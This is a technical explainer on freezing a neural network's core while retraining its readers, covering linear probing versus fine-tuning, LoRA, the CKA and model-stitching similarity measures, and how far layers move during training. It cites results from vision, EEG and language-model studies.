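# Can a neural network's core representations stay fixed while the parts that read them are retrained?

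## What are the core and the reader of a network?

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The list that a layer computes for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, and each number in the list is an activation. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the last layer's output is close to the targets in the training data.

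One can cut such a network in two between any pair of layers. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, a study of networks that learn one task after another, write the cut as

f(x) = h(φ(x))

where x is the input, φ is everything before the cut and h is everything after it. Here φ is the core, also known as the backbone or encoder, and h is a reader. The division matters whenever one trained network has to serve more than one purpose. A company may want a new output for a new task without disturbing the old ones. A researcher may have built a tool that monitors the inside of a model, and then the company updates the model. In both cases it would be convenient if the core could stay as it is while the readers came and went.

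In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the cut between core and reader can come after any block of layers. This is possible because all the blocks work on one running vector, the residual stream, which has the same width throughout. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this idea. Each block takes the stream x, computes some function g of it and adds the result back, so the new stream is x + g(x). After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token. Each block reads the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added, so a change in block 3 reaches block 20 directly as well as through the blocks between them.

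### Kinds of reader

The simplest reader is the output head, which is usually a single linear layer. Lanzillotta and colleagues write it as h(z) = Wz + b, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. If the network is divided at an earlier layer, all the layers after that point form the reader. Both kinds of reader lie on the path from input to output, so changing them changes what the network does.

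Researchers also attach readers that are not part of the original network, such as probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe for language models as a classifier trained to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's representations. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes w·a + b from the representation a and outputs yes if the result is positive.

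A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns a into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, and its decoder rebuilds a as a sum of learned directions, one for each entry in the list. Training penalises both rebuilding error and the use of many entries at once, so only a few directions are active for any one input. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. By mid-2024, they had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters (survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

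A probe or an SAE that only observes a network has no effect on its output, so the network may keep working normally even after the probe has stopped working.

### Features and superposition

What a reader is supposed to extract is a feature, a concept or pattern such as "yellow" or "curved line" that the layer encodes. The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail. Each feature i has a direction v_i in activation space, and the representation is a weighted sum of these directions:

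a = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

where s_i measures how strongly feature i is present in the input. The features may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input; only the step from strengths to activations is linear. A well-known piece of evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". To recover a strength, a linear reader takes a dot product with a readout vector, r_i·a ≈ s_i. Elhage and colleagues call the hypothesis far from trivial, and they offer several candidate definitions of "feature" without committing firmly to one. Where the hypothesis fails for some feature, a good linear reader for it may not exist at all, whatever happens to the core.

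A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but networks may encode more features than that, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pack five features into two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the networks represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, they represented four, arranged as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same kind of toy model and states that once the represented features outnumber the dimensions, their vectors have to overlap.

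Overlap between features makes readings less accurate. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, a reader that points along one feature also picks up 0.31 of each neighbour and −0.81 of each of the two far features. This does little harm if features rarely occur together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the negative part. However, the overlap makes a reader depend on the positions of all the features, not only its own.

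### Freezing, fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Freezing a weight means keeping it fixed while others train.

A popular method sits between the two. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained matrices and trains a small addition to them. For one matrix W₀, in the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the layer then computes with

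W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the addition. With a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of some 16.8 million. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* puts the possible reduction in trained parameters at a factor of 10,000.

B usually starts at zero (*BaLoRA*, 2026), so BA contributes nothing at first. After training, engineers merge BA into W₀, and the deployed model contains only the sum. W₀ therefore stays frozen during training, but the matrix applied to the input changes.

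### Four meanings of "fixed"

Someone who reports that a core stayed fixed may mean any of four things:

- Same weights: the numbers in φ are what they were.
- Same activations: φ(x) is what it was, for every input x of interest.
- Same recoverable information: whatever a reader could once obtain from φ(x), some reader of the same type can still obtain.
- Same behaviour: f(x), the output of the whole network, is what it was.

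The words "of the same type" are needed because a representation can contain information that some types of reader can't extract. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) formalize this in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They fix a family V of permitted readers and measure how much access to the representation Z lowers the best achievable loss in predicting a property Y. This usable information is I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z), where each H is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any member of V reaches. If the core stores a property nonlinearly, little of the information about it is usable when V contains only linear readers, but all of it may be usable when V includes deep networks.

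Freezing some of the weights guarantees only the first meaning, and only for those weights. If engineers freeze layer 10 and train layers 1 to 9, layer 10 multiplies new inputs by its old matrix, so its activations change. LoRA also changes activations, because it leaves W₀ fixed but shifts the layer's output for an input a by (α/r)BAa. Training can also remove recoverable information. If an early layer learns to produce the same output for yellow things and round things, the frozen layers above it cannot restore the difference, because a deterministic function adds no information that its input lacks. Behaviour can change even when the entire core stays the same. If engineers freeze the core and retrain the head with two of the labels swapped, the network gets both classes wrong.

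A complete freeze guarantees more. If every weight between the input and the cut stays fixed, and nothing is added to them, the core returns the same activations for the same inputs, so the activations carry the same information. (Layers that keep running averages of their inputs can be an exception, because those averages can drift during training even when the weights are frozen.) The network's behaviour can still change, because it also depends on h.

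Networks that behave identically can also have different activations and weights. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying a word embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that come next by M⁻¹, changes the activations and weights but not what the model computes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point for a fully connected layer, where replacing activations X with XA and weights W with A⁻¹W leaves the product XW unchanged. Lanzillotta and colleagues report that behaviour can also change while much of the information remains. After training on later tasks, a new linear classifier can still separate old classes that the network's own head has begun to confuse.

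### An example in two dimensions

In a layer with two neurons and two features, "yellow" could have the direction (1, 0) and "round" the direction (0, 1). The reader for yellow is then the vector (1, 0), which returns 1 for a yellow object and 0 for any other, whether or not the object is round.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) treats rotation and change of length as the two elementary changes that continued training makes to a feature vector. If fine-tuning rotates the whole representation by 30 degrees, yellow moves to (0.87, 0.50) and round to (−0.50, 0.87). The old reader still takes the first coordinate, which is now 0.87 times the strength of yellow minus 0.50 times the strength of round. A reader retrained on the rotated core learns the vector (0.87, 0.50), whose dot product is 1 with yellow and 0 with round, so it recovers the strength of yellow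 exactly.

Suppose, instead, that fine-tuning leaves yellow alone and moves round onto it, so that both features have the direction (1, 0).

| Object | Original representation | After rotation | Old reader, after rotation | Retrained reader, after rotation | Representation with round moved onto yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| yellow only | (1, 0) | (0.87, 0.50) | 0.87 | 1 | (1, 0) |
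| round only | (0, 1) | (−0.50, 0.87) | −0.50 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| yellow and round | (1, 1) | (0.37, 1.37) | 0.37 | 1 | (2, 0) |

With a threshold of 0.5, the old reader now classifies the yellow, round object as "not yellow". The rotation preserves all the information, so the error comes entirely from the mismatch between core and reader, which Masip and colleagues call readout misalignment. In the last column, an object that is only yellow and an object that is only round have the same representation, so no reader, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

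Between these extremes the loss is gradual. If round lies at an angle θ from yellow, a linear reader can still cancel round exactly, but its readout vector must have length 1/sin θ, which is 1.4 at 45 degrees and nearly 6 at 10 degrees. The longer vector also amplifies any noise in the activations. When there are more features than dimensions, a linear reader can't cancel the others exactly for every feature. Masip and colleagues give a formula for how much of a layer's capacity each overlapping feature retains.

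### Measures of change

Real cores have thousands of dimensions and nobody knows all the features in advance, so researchers rely on summary measures. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) divides these into representational measures, which compare activations, and functional measures, which compare outputs, and describes each as partial. The missing part is fairly easy to find in the two-dimensional example.

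Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For every object in the table except "neither", which has no direction, the cosine between the old and rotated representations is 0.87. That reveals the rotation, but not that it is harmless to a retrained reader. When round moves onto yellow, the cosine between the old and new yellow directions is 1 even though yellow has become unreadable, because the comparison involves only yellow's own vector and the damage came from another feature. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so a feature that has faded to a hundredth of its former strength still scores 1.

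Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of representations. Let X hold the old activations, one row per input and one column per neuron, let Y hold the new ones, and subtract the mean from every column. Linear CKA, as Kornblith and colleagues define it, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, one draws up for each core a table of how similar every input is to every other and then compares the tables. The result, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it, is the cosine of the angle between the two tables and runs from 0 to 1.

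A rotation preserves all the similarities between inputs, so CKA is exactly 1 for the rotated core. For the core with round moved onto yellow, CKA is 0.71 on the four objects in the table. Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure that ignores rotations but not all invertible linear changes, because they proved that any measure ignoring all such changes gives the same score for all full-rank representations once a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs. Because CKA ignores rotations, it is perfect for the rotated core even though the old reader misclassifies an object.

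CKA can also err in the other direction. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single representation far enough from the rest makes CKA fall sharply, even if all the others are identical. They also built an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA with little change in what the network does. They cite earlier work by Ding and colleagues in which removing low-variance directions hardly changed CKA but significantly reduced probe accuracy. Rare features contribute little variance, so CKA is probably weakest for them. The score also depends on which inputs are used. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that a finite sample is evidence only about the sampled representations, unless those inputs are enough to determine the rest.

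A fresh linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on the activations of the changed core, which is kept frozen. Comparing its accuracy with that of a probe on the old core directly tests whether information is still recoverable. After the rotation, the fresh probe for yellow is right on all four objects. After the collapse, it can be right on at most three, which is 75% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. The collapse erases one distinction entirely, but the 75% figure alone could be mistaken for a partial loss of information about yellow across all the objects.

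Because the new probe adapts to the rotation, it cannot be used to detect that old readers have failed, and it covers only labeled properties. It also does not show whether the network uses the property. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes scored well above chance even on a property that was distributed as random noise in the data.

The remaining measure, model stitching, joins two networks. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines it as taking the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, freezing both, and training a single simple layer between them. The stitching penalty is the loss of the joined network minus the loss of the network that supplied the upper layers. The added layer is necessary because plugging one network straight into another fails even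 if they differ only in the order of their neurons. It also has to be simple, or it would learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained, random network, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

In the example, a stitching layer from the rotated core to the original reader only has to learn to rotate everything back by 30 degrees, and the penalty is zero. With the collapsed core, the direction of stitching matters, because a linear layer can turn the original representation into the collapsed one by adding the two coordinates, but no linear layer can recover the original from the collapsed one. Almudévar and Ortega prove that this asymmetry is general, and they require a good stitch in both directions before they count two representations as functionally similar. Even then, the test covers only what the reader needs for its task. Smith,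 Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained image classifiers, so a low penalty does not prove that two cores hold the same information about their inputs.

Each of these measures rests on an assumption about how much the reader may adjust. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models, mapping one representation onto the other with three sets of permitted maps: rotations only, rotations with uniform scaling, and any linear map with an offset. In every pair, the similarity rose each time the set widened. They compared these scores with CKA only in the fully connected networks, where CKA closely followed the version with rotation and scaling (R² = 0.937). The study did not include transformers, and nobody has yet shown that the pattern carries over to them. Whatever the architecture,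 a head that will be retrained can tolerate any invertible linear change in the core, at least if no direction shrinks into the noise. A probe that will not be retrained tolerates far less, so a high CKA, an accurate new probe or a low stitching penalty is weak evidence that the old probe still works, and one has to run it on the new core and count its errors.

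## How much can retraining only the reader achieve?

Engineers who freeze the whole core can train a new reader on it without affecting the other readers, but they may give up some performance. Researchers usually measure how much by comparing full fine-tuning with linear probing, in which a linear probe on the frozen core produces the network's output for the new task.

Earlier work had mostly found fine-tuning more accurate, as expected, since only fine-tuning can adapt the core to the task. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on test data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) and on test data with the same classes but a different source (out-of-distribution), such as photographs when the training images were sketches. Fine-tuning did better in-distribution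 but, on average, clearly worse out-of-distribution.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a network simple enough to analyse, in which both the core and the head are linear:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The core B is a matrix that turns an input of d numbers into k features, and v is the head. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds their targets, the squared error is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to the core is

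2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

This expression ends in X. For any input direction u perpendicular to all the training inputs, Xu = 0, so the gradient times u is zero and training never changes the features Bu. In the directions that the training inputs span, the features change for as long as the network makes errors. A randomly initialized head makes large errors, so the core changes a good deal before the head fits.

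A small example shows the damage from fine-tuning. Suppose each input has two numbers, the target is their sum, and the pretrained core is already perfect, with B = (1, 1). In every training input the second number is 0. Linear probing learns a head of v = 1, which is right for all inputs. Fine-tuning from v = 0 stops once v times the first entry of B equals 1. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps the difference between the squares of v and that entry constant, so it ends at v = 0.79 and B = (1.27, 1). The training error is zero, but for the input (0, 1) the network returns 0.79 instead of 1. If v had started at 2, the network would return 1.82. Both errors occur because the second entry of B stays at 1 and the head no longer matches it.

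Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the pretrained core is good enough, the head starts at random and the test data includes directions outside the training data, then fine-tuning's out-of-distribution error stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early does not help. In-distribution, fine-tuning does better than retraining only the head. Unless the pretrained core is perfect, generally no linear head fits the training data exactly, but fine-tuning can adjust the core until one does.

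They then tested real image networks whose cores had been pretrained by several methods. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last row is for a remedy that trains the head first and then the whole network.

| Method | In-distribution, 6 datasets | Out-of-distribution, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

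Linear probing, which keeps the core frozen, averages 2.2 points lower than fine-tuning in-distribution and 6.9 points higher out-of-distribution, but the out-of-distribution gap varies widely. Linear probing leads by 18 to 24 points on three of the ten datasets and by 2.5 to 6 on five others. Fine-tuning wins on the remaining two, whose designers tried to replicate the original dataset closely. On one of these, CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning scores 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%.

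The quality of the core matters too. When Kumar and colleagues switched to an older pretrained core that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on a set of animal images, both in-distribution (96% to 92%) and out-of-distribution (71% to 66%). With the better core, linear probing had been more accurate out-of-distribution on the same set. Freezing therefore works better than fine-tuning when the core is good and the new inputs differ a lot from the training data.

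The proposed mechanism fits deep networks only loosely. In the linear model, features outside the training directions do not move at all. In the animal experiment, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, and the out-of-distribution features also moved.

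### Training the head first

The remedy is to train a linear head on the frozen core first, then unfreeze the core and train everything. In the two-number example, the second stage starts from v = 1 with no error, so the gradient is zero and nothing moves. Kumar and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the pretrained core is perfect, but they could not guarantee it for imperfect cores. In their experiments, the method was best or tied for best, within the margin of error, on all ten out-of-distribution datasets. The features of the animal images moved about a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. Because the core still changes, the method reduces the disturbance to other readers that need to keep working but does not eliminate it.

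Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found a second reason for the smaller movement. They approximate training by its first-order effect on the network. In that approximation, the change in the features grows in proportion to the size of the head's weights, while the part of the output change that comes from the features grows with the square of that size. Larger head weights therefore allow the same change in output with less change in the core. In their experiments with a transformer on language tasks, the head's weights grew considerably more during linear probing than during fine-tuning. The larger weights can also make the network's predicted probabilities less accurate. Temperature scaling, which divides all the output scores by one constant, corrects this.

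Results since then are mixed. *FACT* (2026) still uses linear probing and then full fine-tuning as the first two phases of a newer fine-tuning method. However, *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found that training the head first was generally ineffective for large pretrained vision models. It attributes this to small training sets, on which training the full model often lowers accuracy regardless of how the head was initialized. This may not conflict with Kumar's results, because the smallest training sets in those experiments had about 20,000 images.

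In all these comparisons, the second stage starts with a head that already fits, so they don't show whether freezing itself matters. Zhang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Staged Depth Training*, tested this more directly on networks trained to solve physics equations. They trained a shallow network, discarded its head and froze its layers. They then trained new layers and a new head on top before unfreezing everything. As a control, they copied the same shallow layers into the deeper network but let them train from the start. The frozen version ended with 9% to 25% less error than the control in all four settings. Each setting used a single random seed, and the control used learning rates chosen for the staged method, so the true advantage could be smaller.

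### Large frozen cores

The case for never unfreezing the core has become stronger as pretrained cores have improved. In an influential early example, locked-image tuning, Zhai and colleagues (2022) froze a pretrained image encoder and trained a text encoder to produce a vector for each caption close to the vector for its image. To classify a photograph, one writes a caption for each class and picks the class whose caption vector is nearest to the photograph's vector. The caption vectors act as the rows of a linear head, so writing new captions creates a new reader without further training. Among the combinations Zhai and colleagues compared, freezing the image encoder and training the text encoder worked best.

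*DINOv3* (2025) describes an image core with about 7 billion weights, trained without labels. One of its tests uses ADE20k, a dataset where a model must assign every pixel of a scene to a class. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. A single linear layer, which is a very simple reader, reached 55.9 on the frozen core, compared with 49.5 on its predecessor DINOv2 and 42.7 on SigLIP 2, a core trained on images with captions. The best result by any system at the time was 63.0, about 7 points above the DINOv3 score.

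For video, *DINOv3* uses a somewhat larger reader, a four-layer transformer trained on the frozen activations. The table compares the DINOv3 core with V-JEPA 2, a core trained on video. Performance on the first dataset depends mainly on recognizing motion, and performance on the second depends mainly on recognizing the appearance of objects.

| Frozen core | Something-Something V2 (motion), % correct | Kinetics-400 (appearance), % correct |
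|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 70.8 | 88.2 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 75.4 | 84.3 |

With the same type of reader, each core is ahead by about 4 points on one dataset and behind by about 4 on the other. The reader's size makes less difference. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), replacing a one-layer reader with a four-layer one raised average accuracy over six tasks by 1.4 points for a smaller version of the core and 1.0 for a larger one.

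Freezing the core remains the standard way to compare vision models in 2026. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) compares its new LingBot-Vision core with DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, in this way. For V-JEPA 2.1, *MV-JEPA* (2026) reports 47.23 on ADE20k with a linear reader, though its training settings differ from those behind DINOv3's 55.9. Smaller cores also do well on classification. *Carve VFM* (2026) reports that a version of DINOv3 with only 86 million weights averages 90.6% with linear heads over twelve datasets, which include aircraft, birds and medical scans. Its results range from 80.0% on textures to 98.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images.

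Most of these figures compare one frozen core with another. They do not measure how much better the same core would do if it were trained too. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) made that comparison for DINOv3 and an older kind of core pretrained on ImageNet, on two tasks of marking defects in industrial images. With both cores frozen, the results were close, and the ImageNet core was slightly ahead on one task. Full fine-tuning clearly improved DINOv3 on both tasks but the ImageNet core on neither. DINOv3's advantage was that it improved with further training, which a test with a frozen core does not measure.

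### Unfreezing the core of a multimodal model

Operators of a search engine that already runs on a text model have a strong reason to freeze the model, because any change to it alters the vectors of stored documents. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues, 2026) extends such a model to speech, other audio, images, video and scanned documents. The frozen core is a pretrained model that turns a text into one vector. The new trainable parts come before it and consist of encoders for each medium and small networks that convert the encoders' output into something the core can process. Another AI system writes a detailed caption for each training item. The core turns the caption into a vector, and training moves the vector for the image or recording towards it. Text doesn't pass through any of the newly trained weights, so the text search score stays at exactly 49.57 however long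 the other parts are trained.

Kurpath and colleagues also tested unfreezing the core, which here means adding LoRA to it, a milder step than full fine-tuning. They did this for a 0.9-billion-parameter model and for a 2.3-billion-parameter model whose core handles images and video as well as text. The scores come from different benchmarks for different media, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

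| Medium | 0.9B, frozen | 0.9B, change with LoRA | 2.3B, frozen | 2.3B, change with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.57 | −3.13 | 47.94 | −0.65 |
| Speech | 44.43 | +2.67 | 41.55 | −10.53 |
| Other audio | 33.72 | +1.10 | 33.97 | −8.40 |
| Images | 26.23 | +3.81 | 64.80 | −0.46 |
| Video | 18.80 | +5.66 | 55.18 | −0.58 |
| Scanned documents | 46.98 | +4.06 | 58.10 | −0.08 |

At the smaller size, freezing the core preserved text search performance but lowered every other score by 1.10 to 5.66 points. At the larger size, unfreezing the core made every score worse, so freezing it does not appear to hurt performance.

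In the second result, four of the six losses at 2.3 billion parameters are under one point. When Kurpath and colleagues trained the smaller model with three random seeds, scores on the new media had standard deviations of 0.43 to 1.76 points. They report no such check for the larger model. Only the losses in speech and other audio are clearly larger than chance variation, and those are also the two media for which the larger model had to learn a new path into the core. They suggest that changes to the core disturbed this path while it was forming, but they did not test this explanation. A different learning rate or a later start for LoRA might have avoided the damage. The ablation supports freezing the core under this training recipe, but it does not show that larger models in general gain nothing from a trainable core.

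### Adaptation gains that disappeared

Whether retraining the core seems worthwhile also depends on how well the researchers trained the reader they compare it with. For example, Dani and Liebe studied the detection of epileptic seizures from electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity from the scalp. They reported that further training the last block of a pretrained EEG core, without labels, raised ROC-AUC over linear probing by 36.2 points for a core named BIOT and 29.5 for another named CBraMod. ROC-AUC is the percentage chance that a recording with a seizure gets a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 50.

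In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) checked the released code and found two errors in the comparison. First, the code by default adapted a core with random weights, while linear probing used the pretrained one. Second, the probe for CBraMod read the output of a layer meant for reconstructing the signal, with dropout switched on. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training and should be switched off when using a frozen core. After they corrected the probe, the linear probing score on the frozen CBraMod core rose from 65.4 to 92.0.

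When both arms used pretrained weights and the corrected probe, the gain from adaptation was −0.6 points for BIOT (95% interval −3.8 to +2.6) and +0.01 for CBraMod (−0.02 to +0.04). The adapted random core had scored well mainly because random features happened to suit the test data, which came from only two patients. A probe on a random BIOT core beat a probe on the pretrained one by 35.8 points on those two patients, but that advantage disappeared over five other divisions of the patients.

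The researchers then ran the same search over learning rates and other settings for the probes on the adapted and unadapted cores. Across 18 related comparisons on two datasets, the average effect of adaptation ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. Twelve comparisons support a difference of less than 3 points in either direction, and the other six remain unresolved. Johny and Sankoorikal acknowledge that they chose the corrected probe and the later checks after seeing earlier results.

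The study covers one mild form of adaptation and does not prove that the frozen core is sufficient. Fine-tuning BIOT with labels gave a ROC-AUC of 87.5, compared with 55.0 for linear probing on the same pretrained core. Both results come from the same two patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that freezing the core substantially reduces performance. A fair test of freezing needs to compare a well-tuned reader on a frozen core with labeled fine-tuning.

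### What no reader can recover

A reader has access only to the core's output, so retraining it can't recover information the core discards. In Kumar's linear model, if inputs have 10,000 numbers and the core has 100 features, at least 9,900 independent directions of change in the input leave the features unchanged. If the right answer depends on one of those directions, no reader of any size can determine it from the features. The network can still learn it if the core is fine-tuned, because the core receives the original input and can start to encode what it used to discard.

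*V-JEPA-LM* (2026) tests whether a linear probe can identify which of three speeds a video is played at. The probe scored 86.7% on frozen activations from V-JEPA but only 36.4% on those from SigLIP, an image core, where guessing would score 33.3%. SigLIP's activations do contain some information about motion, since another probe identified the direction of movement correctly 97.4% of the time, almost as often as with V-JEPA. An engineer therefore has to test a frozen core on the property the new task requires, because success on a related property may not carry over.

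A larger core of the same type does not always remove the limit. *DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026) trained small readers on frozen DINOv3 cores of several sizes. The readers got steadily better at marking the pixels that belong to blueberries as core size increased, but detection of berry clusters remained extremely poor at every size. The paper attributes this partly to the way the core divides each image into a grid of square patches. The limit is more severe for one robot control policy, which fails when its backbone stays frozen.

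A low score with a frozen core may only mean that the reader is too simple, so the first thing to try is a larger reader on the same activations. If the larger reader also fails but fine-tuning the core succeeds, the information was available in the input, and the frozen core most likely lost it or never encoded it.

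## How far does the core move when everything is trained?

Training can change every weight in an unfrozen core, but in most networks researchers have measured, early layers keep nearly the same representations and late layers change the most.

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found that when image classifiers learned two tasks in turn, their representations changed little in the early layers and significantly in the later ones. They trained three kinds of convolutional network to tell apart five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, then the other five, with a separate output head for each task on a shared core. They measured the change with CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, by comparing each stage's activations before and after the second task. They saw the same pattern in a second experiment, where the classes stayed the same but their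 contents changed, for instance from apples to oranges within "fruits and vegetables".

### Freezing and resetting blocks of layers

A drop in CKA does not show whether the change affects the network's performance, so Ramasesh and colleagues also froze the lowest layers while training on the second task. This barely reduced accuracy on that task, so the network could learn it without changing those layers.

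They then took networks that had finished the second task and reset some layers to their weights from before it. Resetting the highest layers raised accuracy on the first task significantly, and by much more than resetting the same number of the lowest layers. Resetting the highest layers in effect attaches an old reader, made up of the restored layers and the first task's head, to a changed core. The old reader regained much of its accuracy without a new layer to translate between them, so it could tolerate the changes in the early layers.

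Two common remedies for forgetting turned out to stabilize mainly the late layers. One, replay, mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training data. The other, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training only the new head for up to five epochs before the rest also reduced forgetting, which fits the results of Kumar and colleagues on training the head first. Making the networks wider had little effect on forgetting, even over a roughly tenfold range in the number of weights.

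### The same pattern in BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) looked for the pattern in the 12-layer version of BERT, a language model. They fine-tuned it on three tasks: MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words). They used representational similarity analysis, a measure similar to CKA. It computes the cosine similarity between the representations of every pair of inputs in each model, then correlates the two sets of similarities.

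Fine-tuning on MNLI changed BERT's representations the least. Even at the second-to-last layer, their similarity to the original model's was 0.84. With SQuAD, the representations stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Dependency parsing changed them from layer 4 or 5 onwards. Merchant and colleagues found the same pattern when they froze layers from the bottom up. Accuracy on MNLI held up until the freeze reached the last two layers. Accuracy on SQuAD fell once three or fewer layers could still change, and accuracy on parsing fell with fewer layers frozen.

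How deep the changes go therefore depends on the task, and the need for new information does not fully explain the differences. Parsing caused the deepest changes, even though earlier studies had found that probes could recover much of a sentence's grammar from the original BERT. Merchant and colleagues suggest that a parser needs several layers to assemble a tree, but they did not test this.

The amount of change also depends on the input. Representations of MNLI and SQuAD text changed much more than those of ordinary Wikipedia sentences, as expected if training mainly moves features in the directions its data covers. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) also report in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that fine-tuning largely preserves the spatial arrangement of the data points, while moving examples with different labels further apart.

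### Newer language models

The pattern holds in the more recent models researchers have examined, most of them small. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. In every model and task, the geometry of the representations changed most in about the last tenth of the layers. In a worked example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), the early layers kept their structure and CKA was lowest at the third-to-last layer. Three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds gave almost identical profiles across layers (r = 0.99).

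Two things probably contribute to this pattern. Merchant and colleagues point out that the training signal can weaken as it travels back from the output, so the last layers receive the strongest updates. A late layer's activations also reflect weight changes in every earlier layer as well as its own, so they can differ more even if training changes all the layers' weights equally.

The layers that change most are not necessarily the ones that matter most for the task. Li and colleagues estimated how much each internal connection contributes to the output by replacing its activations with those from an input whose key words were masked. The 400 most important connections preserved at least 90% of task performance. They were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers where attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, had changed most. The size of the changes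 is therefore not enough to decide what to freeze to protect an old task. Freezing the components that two tasks shared and training the rest on one task recovered part of the performance that the other task lost under ordinary fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also applied the model's final output head to every layer, a method called the logit lens. The head performed poorly on early layers, and they conclude that these layers hold little information about the task. This is weaker evidence than the CKA-type comparisons, because the head was trained to read the last layer and may perform poorly on early layers even if they hold that information.

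The design of the reader can influence the core more than the new data does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a 2026 study of robot control models, compared a version of OpenVLA that outputs each movement as discrete tokens with one that outputs continuous numbers. Their language-model backbones differed mainly in the final third. By contrast, four versions that all output continuous numbers but were fine-tuned on different sets of tasks had cosine similarities of 0.973 to 0.992 at layer 31 and at least 0.998 at layer 16. These figures compare activations averaged over 30 images, so they could miss changes that cancel out between images. Still, the results suggest that replacing a reader and then training everything can reshape the layers just below it.

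### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

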